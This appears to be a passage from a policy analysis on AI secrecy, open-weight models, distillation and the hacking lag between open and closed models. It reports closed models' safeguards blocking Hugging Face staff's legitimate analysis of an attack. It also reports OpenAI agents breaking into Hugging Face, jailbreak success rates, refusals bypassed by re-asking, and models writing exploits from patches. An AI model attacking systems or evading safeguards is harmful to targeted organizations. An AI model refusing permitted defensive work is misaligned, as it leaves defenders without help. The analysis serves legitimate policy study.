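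Scher proposes that the main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, check that customers are not designing forbidden chips. Chip factories could help by limiting who gets the files needed to prepare a design for their machines. The US government's letters to the same three companies in May 2025 showed that a government can reach chip designers through their software suppliers, at least for a few weeks.

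#### What nobody has tried

No country has used these measures to enforce a ban on AI research, though some of the measures have a long record in other fields. Scher thinks governments could quite easily set up whistleblower schemes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed declarations from several employees that no forbidden research is going on.

Other enforcement tools still need to be invented or made reliable. Inspectors have no finished method for proving which data a company used to train a model. They would also need an AI that reads a company's code, reports only violations and cannot be fooled, plus proof that it had read everything. Limiting chips to approved models would resemble the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record. Some of the precedents are also untested or unproven. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site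 in any member country, but no member has ever demanded one. American intelligence agencies routinely use lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they work for screening staff.

Automated AI research may undermine the whole scheme. Scher expects that by the time any treaty takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A covert project would then need chips and a capable model but few human experts, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. The one advantage is that closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

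### Open weights

More than 200 companies and organizations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They include Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which would become monitors under Scher's proposal. According to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, a post by an investment firm, the letter initially had 25 signatories, and OpenAI and Google signed the day after its release.

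The letter's best argument is that attackers will have advanced AI whatever happens, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can run and adapt themselves. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

An incident that same month supports the first point. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on their own servers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites the episode as a sign of how far American open models have fallen behind.

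The main objection is that a developer cannot recall released weights or update their safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) attributes this objection to Dario Amodei. The letter admits that the developer loses control. Critics such as David Sacks reply that closed-model companies would profit from rules on their open competitors, which is true but does not refute the objection.

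Another reply is that restrictions would achieve little. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment, laboratory access and skills that no text can teach. Closed models offer much of the same written help, and foreign open models will remain available whatever the US government does. This argument is reasonable for biology but applies poorly to hacking, where the attacker needs only a computer and the model can do much of the skilled work.

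The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic, the one major American AI company that did not sign the letter, also opposes a ban. Its statement asked for controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model. The letter opposes "premature restrictions" but does not say when a restriction would stop being premature. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a government should test an open model before its release, and MacCarthy argues that any reason for supervising closed models also applies to open ones.

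#### Antitrust relief for regular releases

Leading AI companies want to cooperate against theft and distillation, but they worry that doing so could violate competition law and have asked Congress for protection. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes requiring any company that takes this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

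American companies release open models on no regular schedule, which makes it hard for developers to plan, so a start-up choosing a model to build its product on often picks a Chinese one. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face, against 36.5% for American ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* predicts that people will adopt the best models wherever they come from, unless trade barriers stop them.

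Chinese models also carry risks. In American government tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. An open American model resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness alone does not explain the weakness.

Each American release would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to its maker's trade secrets. The Manhattan Institute believes that some models meet all three conditions but calls the range narrow, and it may get narrower. The institute's report cites a British government finding that the best open Chinese models trail the best closed models by only four to seven months on hacking tasks. To beat them, American companies would have to publish models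 nearly as capable as ones that officials considered dangerous earlier the same year.

The plan also needs a trustworthy evaluator. The American testing centre, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The Associated Press also reports fears that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Congress could use a different evaluator, but it would have to create one.

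A separate worry, raised by the commentator Ball, is that cheap open models will take the revenue that pays for frontier research. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers who switch have decided the best model is not worth its price, and that Ball cannot claim both that the frontier is very valuable and that free alternatives will destroy the investment in it. This reply is incomplete, because research can be valuable to the public and still fail to pay for itself when others can copy the results cheaply. The article gives more credence to the trade complaint that China may be subsidizing models to sell below cost and damage American firms.

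### What divides them

Supporters of secrecy mostly fear that a hostile government will get a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues fear that anyone will get one, including the Americans. People who want open weights worry more that a handful of companies, or China, will control what everyone else depends on. Someone who changes their mind about which danger is worst will usually change sides, even if all three groups agree on every fact about chips and algorithms.

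Supporters of these approaches also disagree about what rivals will do. Those who favor state-backed protection assume that rivals will steal, and their approach does not require rivals to cooperate. The treaty requires nearly every country that could build superintelligence to comply, but does not require them to trust one another. Supporters of openness assume that foreign developers will keep publishing and that an American restriction would therefore bind only Americans.

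Barnett's finding about small experiments weakens the case for both the treaty and keeping methods secret. If a rival can rediscover many methods with a few chips, a law that hides those methods delays rivals less than it appears to, and a ban is harder to police. The finding does not weaken the case for guarding weights, which nobody can reproduce with so little compute.

The proposals conflict in practice. Treaty inspectors would need to examine training code that a secrecy law would forbid foreigners to see. China's draft export list covers training methods, so showing inspectors that code could also require a licence. Open release of a model that can do AI research would give a covert project the research ability it needs, so it would have to find only the chips.

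Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, look for steps that make sense under more than one of these views. They are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They propose first defining when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If the research met that definition, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. In the meantime, they recommend funding verification technology and trying to lengthen the American lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

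The second aim could undermine the first, because a country that is falling behind has more reason to cheat on a treaty or refuse to sign it. Funding verification now is easier to defend. Scher and colleagues expect secure remote chip monitoring to take another two to five years to develop, so a government that waits to fund it until it wants a treaty will not have it ready.

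## How long AI methods, weights and chip designs stay secret

How much a secrecy law can achieve depends on how soon outsiders would get the same knowledge anyway. A secret can get out in six ways: its owner publishes it, an employee takes it to a new job, a thief copies it, a customer distils it from a model's answers, an engineer works it out from the finished product, or somebody else discovers it independently.

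According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), algorithmic methods can spread through gossip, job changes and attempts to rebuild them from what their owner has made public. The paper also suggests that once one laboratory shows that something can be done, others become willing to spend heavily on repeating it.

Outsiders knew a few general features of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, but not its exact architecture or training techniques. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard test, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half the computation. The team built it without DeepMind's full paper, which came out on the same day as RoseTTAFold in July 2021.

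Model weights stay secret until their owner publishes them or somebody leaks or steals them. Nobody can rediscover them, because a second training run produces different numbers. They can lose most of their value while still secret, once a free model can do the same work.

A rival can take a chip apart and photograph its circuits layer by layer. The photographs show what the manufacturer built, but not the machine settings it used to make a working chip.

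### How distillation works

A language model learns by reading text and adjusting its weights so that the word that actually comes next becomes more likely. In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, writes the text. The distiller sends it a large number of prompts, saves the replies and trains its own model, the student, to make those replies more likely. The student's training reduces this quantity:

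loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's reply, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given everything before it.

A developer distilling its own model has more information to train on than an outside customer does. If the teacher model gives "probably" a 60% chance of coming next and "perhaps" 30%, the developer can train the student model on both numbers, while the customer sees only the word the teacher produced. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the developer's case "white-box" distillation, because the developer can see inside the teacher, and the customer's case "black-box" distillation.

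In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers, then used the reasoning and grades to train its own model.

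These claims come from Anthropic alone, and the same post uses them to argue for chip export controls, which the company has long supported. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers, but outsiders cannot check the account data. There is less evidence for similar suspicions about other models. After testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the suggestion.

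Distillation is hard to stop even when a company is looking for it. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers run large networks of accounts and replace each one that the company closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

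#### What the student does not get

Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher model's behaviour without revealing the teacher's weights, training data, internal calculations or the method that produced them. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen and Llama models on a teacher's replies, then built classifiers to tell student from teacher. Distillation made the classifiers less accurate, but they could still find differences. A student can therefore give answers with much the same meaning as the teacher's without fully copying its behaviour.

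Epoch AI thinks distillation may cut the computation a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. The gains vary widely between tests, and smaller models lose more of the original's performance. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Of the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from it, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

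Distillation can keep a company close behind the leader, but it is a poor way to get ahead. Broad reasoning ability usually also requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, so a follower still has to build the equipment for that. Distillation also stops working if the leader keeps its best model for its own staff. If a government keeps a company's training method secret but the company sells the model worldwide, competitors can still distill it.

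### How far behind open models are

The usual way to estimate how fast abilities spread is to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI did this using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and looked for the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, up from three months in its earlier study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

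Epoch's scores are uncertain, so to judge whether a closed model was "significantly better", it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The 5% rule is generous because Kimi K2.6 could still count as level with a closed model that had a somewhat higher score. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

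The true gap may be even larger, partly because Epoch cannot score closed models that a company never releases. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its private results are also imperfect, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

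#### Hacking

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its first test allowed five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

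The second test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at the time. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro.

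AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they have no active defenders. AISI may also have slightly underrated the open models because it did not try hard to get the best performance from them.

Other groups get similar figures. CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability. It later found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated a 5.7-month lag in hacking, based on 291 tasks.

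| Estimate | Ability | Open models tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking | Several | 5.7 months |
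| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

#### Why the lag is not the lifetime of a secret

The lag of about half a year in these figures is the time open models take to match the leader's benchmark scores, which can be longer or shorter than the time the leader's methods stay secret. An open model can reach the same score by a different route while the leader's method is still secret. A rival may also learn the method in the first week but need three months for a training run, so the method stops being secret long before the rival's benchmark scores reflect it.

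The figures also measure the lag from a model's release, but the developer may have had the method long before then. And because they compare closed models with open ones, they can miss cases where another closed company learns the secret first and tells nobody.

If free models catch up after four to eight months, someone who steals the weights of a year-old model gets little that they could not have downloaded. Protecting weights therefore matters most in the months just before and after a model's release.

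### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released the first versions of o1, the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI said in general terms that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. It withheld the details and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which made the reasoning harder to distil into other models.

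DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1, it published the weights of R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up with closed models on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. On the same test, open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

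The figure of 130 days overstates how long OpenAI's method stayed secret from DeepSeek, which must have had a working method by November 2024 at the latest. It may overstate the time for other companies too. Epoch reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the approach within about two weeks of the announcement. The figure may also be too low, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. The only firm date is 20 January 2025, after which anybody could read how to train a model of this kind.

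An American order could not have prevented that, because it would not have bound DeepSeek. OpenAI could have protected its lead better by not releasing o1, since the release showed every rival that the idea worked, but then it could not have sold access to the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld the whole Mythos Preview model in April 2026, but the company's lead in hacking ability still looks short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April. AISI, whose tests include a simulated network attack, says the two models showed two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded.

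Nothing suggests that OpenAI copied anything. Training and testing a model takes months, so GPT-5.5 must have been well advanced before Anthropic first mentioned Mythos publicly. Two companies with similar chips, staff and ideas had reached similar results at about the same time. Secrecy laws are least effective when companies develop similar models independently, because there is no leak to prevent.

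GPT-5.5 matched Mythos more closely on some tasks than on others. In a review of the public evidence for Epoch AI, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) found Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing working attacks, and about seven months ahead of the general trend. They were less sure that it was much better at finding flaws, because the companies using it had also started spending far more on looking for them.

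Open models came later. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. By the company's figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. It trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a test of writing attacks. If GLM-5.3 was behind closed models by Epoch's gap of six to seven months, it would match those from the start of the year, before Mythos. Anthropic's restraint may therefore have kept some of Mythos's skill at writing attacks out of general use for several months. It did far less to keep other American companies from acquiring similar abilities.

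### Seven-nanometre chips

Manufacturing know-how spreads more slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had hired Liang Mong-song, a former senior researcher at TSMC and Samsung, in 2017. By mid-2021 SMIC was shipping a simple 7-nanometre chip for Bitcoin mining, which the analysis company TechInsights discovered a year later by taking one apart. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a much more complex SMIC processor of the same generation.

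SMIC took about three years to reach a simple chip and five to reach a difficult one, compared with 130 days for R1. It had an experienced engineer from the start, and TSMC's chips were on sale for anyone to examine. But it still had to run expensive machines thousands of times until most of the chips worked, and practical skill of this kind is hard to steal by copying files.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, though. SMIC started further behind, whereas DeepSeek was already close to the leaders in language models. The Dutch government had also kept SMIC from buying the newest lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process did not use them, so SMIC could follow the same path with older equipment, but it had less room to improve afterwards. Some of the five years are therefore due to a lack of machines, not knowledge,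 which is a reason to expect more from controls on machines than from secrecy about how to use them.

A chip design probably becomes outdated sooner than a manufacturing process, because the company that designed it usually replaces it within a year or two.

### How long a secret method keeps its lead

A simple sum shows how quickly a secret method can lose its advantage even if it never leaks. Suppose that a method lets its owner train a given model with g times less computation. Outsiders don't have it, but their other methods improve, so that each year they need r times less computation than the year before. If they need C today, they need C ÷ rᵗ after t years, while the owner needs C ÷ g. Outsiders draw level when rᵗ = g, which gives

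t = ln g ÷ ln r

If a secret gives its holder a threefold advantage (g = 3), outsiders who improve threefold a year catch up in one year. Those who improve sixfold a year catch up in ln 3 ÷ ln 6 = 0.61 years, or 7.4 months. The table gives the lead in months.

| Gain from the secret | r = 2.3 | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 times | 15.8 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
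| 10 times | 33.2 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 10.0 |

The results depend heavily on r, which nobody knows well. The rates of 2.3 and 3 come from Mertens and colleagues and the draft treaty, respectively. The columns for 6 and 16 are assumptions about a follower that improves much faster, for instance because it can distil the leader's models or learn from its published work, in which case the leader's openness would shorten its lead.

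Training efficiency may not improve at a steady rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the claim that the improvement is exponential. It argues that much of the work consists of tuning for particular chips and a particular model size, which can only yield limited gains, and that better data and distillation account for important gains. If that is right, a follower might catch up in one jump and then make no progress for a year, which the formula cannot represent.

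The calculation also leaves out any further progress by the owner. A laboratory that finds a new method every few months can stay ahead indefinitely, even if each secret gives it only a short lead. An old secret can still be valuable after outsiders catch up, because they may be able to add it to their own improvements and gain another factor of three.

Even so, the calculation gives a rough check on how long a legal order should last. A one-year patent secrecy order on a threefold improvement would last as long as the lead if r is 3. If r is 16, outsiders would catch up in under five months, and for the remaining seven the order would mostly restrict the inventor and her potential collaborators. Renewing it for a second year would be hard to justify in either case, unless outsiders could still gain by adding the method to their own. At the faster rates, a government that needed seven or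 eight months to write a new rule would finish after the advantage had gone.

A tenfold improvement, by contrast, stays ahead for ten months even at r = 16, and for more than two years at r = 3. Officials would therefore do better to protect a few very large discoveries than to restrict methods in general, but they would have to recognize those discoveries early, often before a large training run had shown their value.

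### What can be controlled after release

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. He begins with the June directive on Anthropic's models. That shutdown showed that a chokepoint is useful only if someone there can tell permitted users from forbidden ones.

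The weights themselves are no longer such a point, and the safeguards trained into them are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Computing power is a better candidate for control, because the largest open models need many costly chips to run well and the cloud companies that rent out chips usually know who is paying. But this control also weakens with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. Open models are also getting cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

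A developer still controls what it has not released, such as the training code, the data and the next model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but, according to Axios, held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

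Two weeks is enough to warn people and repair a few urgent flaws. It is hardly enough for most organizations to install the repairs.

### When a few months are worth having

A delay is valuable if somebody can use the time to finish a job that removes the danger. Repairing software is the best example. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes part of the increase to better ways of directing the models and filtering their results, so early access does not explain all of it. Still, an attacker with a similar model in October could not use the flaws fixed in April against an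 updated browser.

Publishing a fix creates a new risk, however, because a skilled reader can work out from the changed code what was wrong. Few people used to have the expertise to do this. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, given 18 recent Firefox fixes, wrote working attacks from 8 of them without help. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, where the source code is not available, it produced 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

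An open model could do something similar by the autumn. Firefox's programmers publish fixes to its code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This protects them less now that a model can reconstruct the flaw from the fix. Hiding the fix until the update is ready would help more, as would installing the update within days. A lead of four to seven months over open models is plenty of time to patch a browser that updates itself, but perhaps not a hospital's older machines.

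American companies also limit access to their strongest hacking models to a few hundred approved organizations, but nobody can know in advance who will be attacked next, as ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out. The clearinghouse in the June executive order could partly solve this by sharing fixes with organizations that don't have access to the models.

Strong hacking tools probably can't be kept to well-meaning users in the long run, but delaying their spread can still be useful, because an attack does less harm after a hospital has patched its systems than before. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes a joint warning from the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies to mean that they no longer believe such tools can be restricted in this way.

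This case is harder to make for a training method, because nobody can issue a patch that makes cheaper training harmless. A government that hides such a method for eight months benefits only if it uses the time, for example to secure data centres, test the models the method produces or negotiate with a rival.
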